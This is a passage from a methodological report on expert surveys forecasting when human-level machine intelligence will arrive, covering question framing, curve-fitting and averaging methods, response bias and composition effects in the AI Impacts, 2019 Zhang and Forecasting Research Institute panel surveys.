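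A change in the mix of question versions cannot account for the whole HLMI shift between 2022 and 2023. The fixed-years version gives later dates, yet respondents who received it in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample.

The framing effect weakens comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities in 2012–13, while AI Impacts has combined the two versions of the question since 2016. Some of the apparent delay from 2040 to 2061 may therefore come from the form of the question, as well as from the stricter definition of HLMI.

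### Whether near-term milestones moved too

The survey also covers narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or writing a bestselling novel. Respondents estimate when each will become feasible, which AI Impacts defines as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey included 39 of these tasks, 32 of which had also appeared in 2022. Each respondent considered four, giving about 250 estimates per task.

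Between those two waves, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18, but that standard deviation across 32 tasks would normally imply a standard error of about 0.35. The average shift is distinguishable from zero with either standard error, but it is much smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI.

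Part of the contrast comes from how far away the milestones were. Respondents in 2023 expected all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years, which leaves little room for a 13-year shift. If a task was seven years away in mid-2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it would have been about 4.7 years away in October 2023, a fall of a third. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%. The two falls are proportionally similar, although more than half of the fall for the nearby task is due to time passing.

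In the test results for occupations, distant milestones also tended to move by more years. These results cover only respondents to the fixed-probabilities version.

| Milestone | Fall in years until a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
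| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation to be automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The expected wait for an automated truck driver hardly changed in this group. When Grace and colleagues combined both versions of the question, however, the expected dates for automating truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers all moved earlier, the last by about 22 years. The intervals for the most distant milestones are too wide to show that the date for FAOL moved more than the date for AI research did.

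The evidence that forecasts for individual tasks changed is weak. On the same test, the predicted wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, compared with the one or two expected by chance. If the test does measure years remaining, only the fall for writing a bestselling novel, about six years, is clearly larger than the time between the surveys.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts over the longer period from 2016 to 2023. Of 18 near-term tasks, 15 had predicted dates that moved later and three had dates that moved earlier, while the predicted date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

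Some of this pattern is an artefact of asking about events that are close, though it may also suggest that researchers were disappointed by recent progress but more hopeful about the distant future. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of 32 milestones by 2026. In a 2023 survey, the date for a milestone due in 2026 could move at most three years earlier, and the date for one due before 2023 couldn't move earlier at all. Either date could move later by any amount. A respondent in 2023 who thought AI still couldn't do something due in 2020 had to give a later date. The date for HLMI was 2061, so it could move by decades in either direction.

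That can't be the whole explanation, because the dates for some distant milestones also moved later. In 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to replace surgeons by 2053, and in both 2022 and 2023 they gave a later date. The dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later. Of the four occupations, only AI researcher was given an earlier date. Researchers may have become more optimistic about AI doing research and less optimistic about robots doing manual work or dealing with customers, but four occupations are too few to show a pattern.

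The HLMI date doesn't follow from the milestone dates. In 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, but they expected HLMI in 24. HLMI requires machines to outperform people at every task, so it should not arrive before AI can do a task that people can do, though people may not be able to solve such a problem by then. Publishable mathematical theorems are a clearer comparison because mathematicians already prove them. Respondents expected AI to do so in 22 years, only two years before HLMI, and to manage most of the other tasks much sooner. They seem to base the HLMI date largely on tasks that the list barely covers, or on a general impression rather than estimates for separate tasks.

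### Other signs of a change in outlook

AI Impacts also asks researchers whether progress in their area was faster in the first or second half of the time they had worked in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The rise from 2022 to 2023 is modest given that the HLMI date moved by 13 years between those surveys. However, the question measures acceleration, so someone who had seen very rapid progress throughout could still report no acceleration. The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their area for only five years.

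The researchers also derived a third kind of estimate from a related question. They asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another fifteen. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Each projection covers only one area, so the median isn't a forecast of AI that can do everything, and the slowest area could take much longer.

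The median estimates of the chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow HLMI within two years, and within thirty, were the same in 2023 as in 2022. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected superintelligence sooner than those in 2022 mainly because they expected HLMI sooner.

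## Combining individual answers into one forecast

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047, which is the survey's date for HLMI. Other reasonable methods give different dates from the same answers, so anyone tracking these estimates needs to know which method produced each figure.

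### Fitting a curve to three answers

In the 2023 survey, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. An analyst using only that version could report the answers as they stand. But only half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and Adamczewski points out that the two kinds of answer can't be averaged until each person's answers have been turned into a full curve. An analyst also needs curves to compare surveys, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey.

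Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If x is the number of years after the survey, the probability density is:

f(x) = x^(k−1) × e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines how the probability is spread. If k is 1, arrival is most likely immediately, and if k is larger, it is most likely some years later. The constant Γ(k) makes the total probability 100%. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI already exists or that it may never exist.

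A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an analyst can make it pass through any two of a respondent's points, but the formula then determines the third. For the respondent above, the curve through the 10% and 50% points has a shape of about 1.5 and reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the stated 50. The fit is worse for the median answers on full automation of labour (FAOL), which were 40, 70 and 100 years. A curve through the first two of those points reaches 90% after about 112 years, 12 years too late, because the answers are evenly spaced and every gamma curve has a longer tail on the late side.

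When no curve fits all three points, the analyst needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. Such a rule is a loss function, which scores the mismatch between the stated probabilities p and the curve's probabilities q at the same years. Grace and colleagues minimise the squared error:

Squared error = Σ (p − q)²

Adamczewski argues for the log loss instead:

Log loss = −Σ [p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

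Squared error and log loss differ most near 0% and 100%. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve's odds were several thousand to 1, compared with the respondent's 9 to 1. Under squared error, this miss counts about the same as fitting 60% to a stated 50%, because both are off by about ten percentage points. Under log loss, the first miss exceeds a perfect fit's loss by about 26 times as much as the second.

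Squared error penalizes misses at the extremes so lightly that its worst fits match two points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski estimates that this method fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly.

Yet the group forecast hardly changes when he switches to log loss, or when he replaces the gamma with other standard families or with "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three points. He suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The choice of curve therefore matters little for a group's date, but it could matter a lot when tracking one person's 10% or 90% date from wave to wave, because a bad fit could show a change that the person never reported.

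### Averaging across people

An analyst can combine people's curves either by choosing a year and combining the probabilities they give for it, or by choosing a probability and combining the years in which their curves reach it.

Averaging the years people give is unreliable because answers have no upper limit, so a few very large ones can dominate the mean. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Most methods therefore combine probabilities instead.

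Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by some year at 1%, 10% and 80%. Their mean is 30.3% and their median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend, converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people and converts the result back:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.165

0.165 / 1.165 ≈ 14%

The methods also react differently when one person's answer changes.

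| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 80% | 30.3% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 80% | 30.0% | 10% | 7% |
| 1%, 20%, 80% | 33.7% | 20% | 18% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32% |

If the most sceptical person goes from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely moves, while the geometric mean of odds halves. That drop is reasonable if the person has grounds for choosing 0.1% over 1%. But if people choose tiny numbers just to express strong doubt, the group forecast will change a lot because of estimates they didn't mean literally.

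The geometric mean of odds also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the group's forecast 0%, whatever the others answer, unless someone else answers 100%, which leaves the forecast undefined. The method therefore can't be used on the unadjusted AI Impacts data, in which the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limit. In the three-person example, raising every answer below 10% to 10% takes the geometric mean of odds from 14% to 27%. For the real data, he found that limits of roughly 10% and 90% gave about the same curve as the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean thus gives extreme answers about as little weight as a method that replaces every answer outside those limits, even though the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

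The median still works when someone gives a probability of zero, and it gives the same forecast whether it is taken over people's probabilities or over their dates. Adamczewski suspects that this agreement is a theorem but offers no proof. It does hold for an odd number of people whose probability curves rise steadily. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% when more than half of the people give 2050 at least a 50% chance. Those are the same people whose own median dates are 2050 or earlier, so the median of everyone's dates is also 2050 or earlier.

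A tracker that uses the median can report a large shift in expert opinion when only a few people have changed their minds. This can happen when opinion is split, as it was in 2023 on whether full automation of labour (FAOL) would happen by 2080 or 2100. If 51 people in a hundred say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%. If two of the sceptics switch to 100%, the median jumps to 100%, while the mean rises from 49% to 51%.

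The mean also produces a flatter curve than the median. It starts rising sooner and approaches 100% later. For early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean above the median. For late years, most people are nearly certain, and a few doubters pull the mean below the median. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations in the survey.

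Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a fourth method in *Forecasting AI Progress*, their 2019 survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then drew a single curve using the median shape and the median scale. They had planned to average probabilities, as AI Impacts does, but switched because earlier research had found the median of parameters more accurate and because it is less sensitive to outliers. They kept the original method as a check. The new curve was steeper, which they attribute partly to the fact that fitting a gamma curve means treating HLMI as certain to arrive.

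Another drawback of taking the two medians separately is that the shape and scale only make sense together. The mean waiting time of a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three people have shapes of 1, 2 and 6 and scales of 60, 10 and 20, so their mean waiting times are 60, 20 and 120 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20, which gives a group curve with a mean of 40 years. None of the three people has that mean, and the median of their means is 60 years.

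These methods also affect what "median" means in a headline. Sarma and colleagues write that the 2023 survey "puts the median at 2047". That is the year in which the mean of all the curves reaches 50%, but a reader could easily take it for the middle researcher's answer.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski applied his preferred methods to the 2023 survey. He pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight. He fitted his flexible curves and took the median.

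| Curve for the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, as published | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combined curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table prints 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but his text and the published paper both give 2116.

The new curve reaches 20% seventeen years later than the published HLMI curve and 50% twenty-six years later, but it reaches 80% seven years earlier. The later 50% date comes mostly from pooling answers to the two questions. When Adamczewski applied his methods to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones.

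Adamczewski gets an early 80% date by taking the median, which keeps respondents who expect automation to take centuries from stretching the curve to later dates. Around 2110, the published HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is just under 50%, so an equal mixture of the two would be at about 65% and would need many more years to reach 80%.

He is candid about how sure he is of each choice.

| Choice | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
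|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of answers | High | Very high |
| Pooling HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Taking the median instead of the mean | High | Very low |
| Using flexible curves | Minimal | High |

He has the least confidence in the two choices that move the dates. He considers the mean a reasonable option and prefers the median only because it works the same way in both directions. His date of 2073 is therefore weak evidence that AI Impacts was wrong by 26 years, but much stronger evidence that a 50% date from this survey depends on decisions the respondents didn't make.

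Adamczewski suggests summarizing the forecast in one sentence, as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than publishing a single year. This shows readers how uncertain the forecast is, but the gap between the two dates also depends on the method. The gap is 55 years on his curve and 79 on the published HLMI curve.

### One survey, two dates

A change of method can shift the estimates in a series even when the answers stay the same. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts' method of averaging the curves gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Zhang and colleagues reprocessed the same answers using the median of parameters and got 2058.

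The three-year difference between 2061 and 2058 is enough to reverse the direction of a trend. The main sample in the 2019 survey gave 2060, which is one year earlier than the published 2061 but two years later than 2058, the figure produced by the same method. Neither shift means much, since the two-year shift was not statistically significant and the 2019 question defined HLMI less strictly, as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Still, a chart of each survey's headline figure would show forecasts moving earlier, when the figures from the same method move later.

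A tracker should therefore reprocess the individual answers from every wave by one method, including the same rules for discarding faulty answers, before comparing waves. Anyone can do this for the 2023 survey, because AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses and Adamczewski has released code that lets users change the curve and the averaging method. Where the individual answers are unavailable, the tracker can at least mark on the chart where the method changed.

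AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, but the methods note in Portfolio's report on the latest results, from December 2024, describes the sample without explaining how AI Impacts combined the answers. If it averaged the curves as before, the 2047 and 2042 forecasts are comparable, but if it switched methods, the switch could account for some of the five-year difference.

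The mean is the sensible default for this series because the published dates from 2016 to 2023 all use it. Calculating the median for every wave as well would help test whether a shift toward earlier dates depends on the method. If both move earlier by similar amounts, it probably doesn't. If only the mean moves, the likely cause is a change among the people with unusually high or low forecasts.

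### Publishing the spread

The same change in an average can come from very different changes in individual answers. Suppose the mean chance of HLMI by 2050 rises from 30% to 40% between two surveys. Everyone might have raised their estimate by ten points, or one person in ten might have gone from 0% to 100% while the rest kept their earlier answers. The first would suggest that the whole field had been persuaded by some piece of evidence, and the second that only a small group had changed their minds.

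AI Impacts' charts show a random selection of individual curves and a 95% confidence interval around the average. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing respondents and measuring how much the average varies. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, and its width roughly halves when the number of respondents quadruples. Grace and colleagues warn that the interval is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people took part, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

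Individual forecasts vary widely. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. In his combined data, the shaded band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Some of that spread comes from how the questions were asked, as the answers about retail salespeople show. Among respondents who named a year for each probability, about 85% expected an even chance of automating the job by 2043 or sooner. Among those who gave a probability for each year, the median chance by 2043 was 50%. Pooling the two groups makes researchers look more divided than if everyone had answered the same version. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. A tracker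 can separate the effect of the question's format from disagreement among researchers by publishing the middle half for each version as well as for the whole sample.

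## Allowing for who answers

A survey's average depends on who answered as well as on what they think. Surveyors choose whom to invite, most invitees never reply, panel members drop out between waves, and the field gains and loses researchers. Any of these can cause a composition effect, in which a group's forecast moves because its membership has changed, without any individual changing their mind.

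A constant bias does little harm when tracking changes. If a survey always attracts people whose estimates are five years earlier than the field's, every published date is five years too early, but the differences between waves are still right. If the bias is five years in one wave and zero in the next, a chart will show a false five-year delay.

### Who is on the list

AI Impacts invites people who published at six leading AI venues the year before, so a researcher who stops publishing drops off the list. For the December 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 email addresses, according to Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues.

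An invented example shows what this could do to a forecast. Suppose academics give AGI a 20% chance by 2035 and company researchers give it 65%. If the company share of the sample falls from 20% to 5%, the mean falls from 29% to about 22%:

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 65% = 29%

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 65% = 22.25%

Now suppose that everyone also becomes more confident, and both groups raise their estimates by five points. The mean in the second survey is then 27.25%, still lower than in the first. An analyst who knows each group's size and average can split the change into two parts:

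Change in mean = Σ (old share × change in view) + Σ (change in share × new view)

Only the first part, +5 points, reflects people changing their minds. The second part is −6.75 points, and the two add up to the fall of 1.75 points.

The real gap between academics and company researchers may be much smaller. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors, including work in industry or academia, had no statistically significant association with the HLMI dates respondents gave in 2023. The 2019 survey gave the same result for academics. But "industry" includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model. If researchers at the frontier companies do expect HLMI sooner, their disappearance from the venues pushes the survey's date later, and the date moved from 2047 to 2042 despite that effect.

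Other lists select people by their interest in the subject. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI-conference group gave the earliest dates. It made up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents, because its members were the most likely to reply.

An open survey doesn't draw its respondents from a list. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who chose to take part in its forecasting exercise the year before. That is twelve years earlier than the date AI Impacts respondents gave in December 2024. Some of the gap comes from its definition of HLMI, which covers only cognitive tasks, but a survey run by a group known for forecasting early dates probably also attracts people who expect them.

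### Who replies

In 2023 AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. Emails to 1,607 of them bounced, and 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those with a working address. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this rate as normal, citing an analysis of 199 online surveys that suggests a response rate of about 10% for a list this long. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%.

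A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Suppose 15% of the people contacted respond, and half of those respondents expect HLMI before a certain year. They make up only 7.5% of the people contacted. The 85% who didn't respond could all agree with them or all disagree, so the true share of everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who didn't respond.

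AI Impacts first tried to stop opinions from influencing who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, one group was offered $50 and another nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone the money. They also sent at least four reminders.

In 2023, 95% of participants finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages. Only 73% of participants finished in 2022, which could have made the two waves hard to compare, but the share who gave a usable HLMI answer was 62% in both years. The people who quit in 2022 therefore probably did so after that question.

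Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

A missing group distorts the date only if its members would have given different dates. People who took their first degree in Asia are the clearest case, because they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. Dividing by 0.84 gives a share of about 46% among those invited. Correcting for the difference would therefore move the survey's date earlier by roughly 7% of 11 years, which is less than a year.

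People with a strong interest in the topic may also be over-represented. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers probably are, but that there are too few of them to matter much. In 2023, 7.6% of those asked said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI will arrive. Even if all of them were certain it would come by 2047, leaving them out would lower the survey's chance of HLMI by that year only from 50% to about 46%. Enthusiasts could therefore shift the date somewhat, but they can't account for most of the forecast.

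These checks cover only characteristics that anyone can look up. Two professors with the same citation count, employer and region could still differ in how seriously they take the question, and one who thinks it is silly may ignore the invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined for this reason. A very small informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts' researchers doubt the figure is that high.

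The 2024 survey raises a harder problem for tracking, because the response rate changed. Counting every address, including those that bounced, it fell from about 14% in 2023 to 10%, a loss of roughly a quarter. Could that explain the five-year move from 2047 to 2042? If the other three quarters gave 2042 and nobody had changed their mind, the missing quarter would need to have expected HLMI around 2062:

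0.75 × 2042 + 0.25 × 2062 = 2047

This is approximate, but a twenty-year gap between people who answered and people who stopped answering would be nearly twice the gap between regions. A change in who replied could plausibly account for a year or two of the shift, but hardly all of it.

### The 2019 survey and the people asked twice

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and a panel at the same time. For the new sample, they wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences in September 2019. Some received a form with questions missing, so the team sent a corrected one in March 2020. In all, 524 people replied (20%), but 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and 289 gave usable answers about HLMI.

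For the panel, the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. As far as the team knew, no one had gone back to the same people for a forecast of AI progress before.

| Group | 2016 median | 2019 median | Definition used in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 2058 | 2060 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them |
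| People asked both times (49) | 2062 | 2076 | Every task, done better and more cheaply than human workers |

The average in the first row was stable, which Zhang and colleagues read as a sign of stable opinion, but the definition had changed. The new one allowed machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks and set no limit on cost, so people who hadn't changed their minds should have given an earlier date. It also dropped the assumption that science continues undisrupted, which should have pushed dates later. If the looser criteria mattered more than the dropped assumption, people's expectations moved later by more than the two years recorded.

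The panel answered the original question, so the definition can't explain its fourteen-year delay. When the team randomly assigned answers to the two years, differences that large came up about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance.

The detailed results are another reason for caution, because each person got the same version of the question both times and only one version produced a delay.

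| Version | Median answer to | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The typical date in the first group moved slightly earlier, from 2063 (47 years from 2016) to 2059 (40 years from 2019). In the second group, the chances more than halved, even though the deadlines were three years later. Tested separately, the first group's change had a p-value of 0.86 and the second's 0.026. With two tests, the threshold for each should normally be 0.025, so even the second result narrowly misses significance. A general loss of confidence among researchers should have appeared in both groups.

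The survey can't show that established researchers became more sceptical while optimistic newcomers held the average steady, even though the two rows of the first table together suggest it. The panel's shift may be due to chance, and the two groups answered different questions. To test this explanation, the team would have needed to give some of the newcomers the 2016 definition.

The forecasts for narrower tasks fit this explanation a little better. In the general sample, the dates for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, with an AI-written bestseller moving from 2059 to 2034. This happened even though the 2019 question set a higher bar, asking when someone would achieve the task and make it public instead of when it would be feasible. The panel's dates did not move earlier, and members who received the fixed-probabilities version gave later dates than before. But only 41 panel members answered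 these questions, and the higher bar could explain their later dates.

Dropouts also made the panel less representative. Among the 2016 respondents, 29% of those who didn't return had earned their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, which may help explain why the 2016 estimate from the 49 who returned was already four years later than the full sample's. Dropout can't have directly caused the fourteen-year shift, because the same 49 people gave both dates. But the shift could still be a poor guide to how the other respondents' views changed, if those who left changed their minds differently.

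### When the field itself changes

Even if everyone responded, a survey would still show composition effects because the population of AI researchers keeps changing. For example, if the share educated in Asia rose by ten percentage points, the average date would be about a year earlier, based on the 11-year gap from 2023. Seniority seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on HLMI dates, although each group they compared had only 36 to 65 people.

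This kind of shift differs from a sampling error. If the field really has more people who give early dates, an earlier average describes it correctly, but the change doesn't show that new evidence persuaded anyone. A minister who wants to know what researchers think today can use the average as it stands, but would need to remove the composition effect before treating its movement as a sign that the technology has advanced.

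### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to choose invitees by the same rule in every wave, which prevents changes that the surveyors cause themselves. When AI Impacts changed its rule in 2023, it could measure the effect, and the HLMI dates given by authors from the old and new venues differed by only about three months. But even under a fixed rule, the kinds of people invited can change. AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2024 as in 2023, but the frontier companies were publishing less at them.

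Reweighting gives more influence to groups that are under-represented among the respondents. In the invented example, giving each company researcher 4.75 times the weight of an academic would restore their 20% share. This makes the average less precise. With 1,580 respondents, 79 of them from companies, the weighted average would be about as precise as one from 1,070 equally weighted people. More seriously, the 79 all still publish, and their colleagues who no longer do may think differently. If no company researchers had answered, reweighting couldn't restore their share at all. The analyst also has to decide what share company researchers should have, and can't work that out from the data.

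In an overlapping panel, surveyors keep some members from each wave to the next and add new ones. They can compare returning members' answers with their earlier ones to find changes of mind, and with newcomers' answers to see whether the rest of the field is changing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters. But no panel can recover the opinions of members who leave, and answering the same questions repeatedly may make those who stay less typical.

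Panels also need to be large. If the fourteen-year shift in 2019 was real, and answers varied as much as they did in that year's matched group, a panel would have needed roughly 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In 2019, 14% of the original respondents ended up in the matched group. At that rate, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 would yield a matched group of nearly 390, enough for a useful test.

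The most direct remedy for non-response is to go back to a random sample of the people who didn't reply, offer them more money and ask only one or two questions. Some will still refuse, and they may be the ones who differ most. Müller and Bostrom got three answers from the 28 people they pressed. A cheaper check is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. If those who needed reminders give later dates, the people who never replied may also expect later dates.

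### Representative opinion and accurate opinion

All of these remedies are meant to estimate the average view of a defined group. That average is useful for learning what AI researchers believe, for instance to test a claim that nobody in the field expects HLMI soon. But it may not be the best estimate of when HLMI will arrive, because the typical researcher may be a poor forecaster.

A well-chosen panel can still be wrong as a group. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI system to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, and a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. But Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on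 questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so the panel's error doesn't mean that people with early dates forecast better.

A representative survey and a forecast can require different weights on the same answers. A representative survey should count researchers at frontier companies in proportion to their numbers. In a forecast, they might deserve more weight because they see systems before release, or less because their employers benefit when people expect AGI soon. People who track these estimates should set the weights before seeing the answers, because otherwise they could choose weights that move the date in the direction they prefer.

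## Following standing panels and open forecasting platforms

Surveys of conference authors produce new timeline estimates every year or two. A standing panel can answer questions every few weeks, and an open platform's forecast can change on any day.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. They wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they looked beyond researchers who publish machine-learning papers and drew up lists for four groups.

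| Group | Main sources | On the list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 |
| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, conferences on AI | 773 | 66 |
| Industry | Contributors to frontier models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 |
| Policy | Research staff at leading AI policy institutions | 881 | 96 |

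These groups add up to 280 people. The published total of 339 experts presumably includes people recruited in other ways, such as through recommendations from participants, which led to another 172 invitations.

Only 3.5% of the people on the industry list took part, compared with 10.9% of those on the policy list. Murphy and colleagues found that the four groups' forecasts differed little, and rarely to a statistically significant degree, so the shortage of industry members may not distort the median much. But those who joined may differ from colleagues who turned down a monthly survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes. The researchers' main results don't change when they reweight the answers so that the panel matches the original lists on observable characteristics.

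The institute also invited 67 superforecasters and recruited members of the public for comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. That survey opened on 18 August 2025 and the eighth opened on 20 April 2026, so in practice the surveys have been about six weeks apart. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to start repeating earlier questions in the second year.

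Most of the questions will have a verifiable answer by a stated date. For example, panellists forecast what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. Some questions had answers by the end of 2025, while others run to 2040. The institute wants to know whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold different views about the distant future from those who are less accurate.

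It also pays panellists for accuracy, using a scoring formula that earns them the most, on average, when they state what they really believe. This incentive can't do much for the AGI question, because the study is planned to last a few years and a panellist who gives 2050 can't be paid for being right in that time. The AGI date therefore depends more on panellists' conscientiousness than the short-range forecasts do.

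### The panel's AGI dates

In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance that the experts' conditional date falls by 2039 and a 75% chance that it falls by 2065. If these are medians of individual answers, as the institute's usual method suggests, they measure a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI answers divide the same way, the standard deviation of the whole panel's forecast is about 1.4 times that of a typical member's forecast.

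The institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, compares new answers with earlier ones only for questions about AI's impact, despite its title. In the first and eighth waves, panellists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

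| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so the increases aren't due to a change in who responded. The institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level and the rest stayed within one level. Many of the larger changes therefore cancelled out, so the rise in the average is a poor guide to how a particular expert's forecast changed. The average also isn't an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and someone could expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner.

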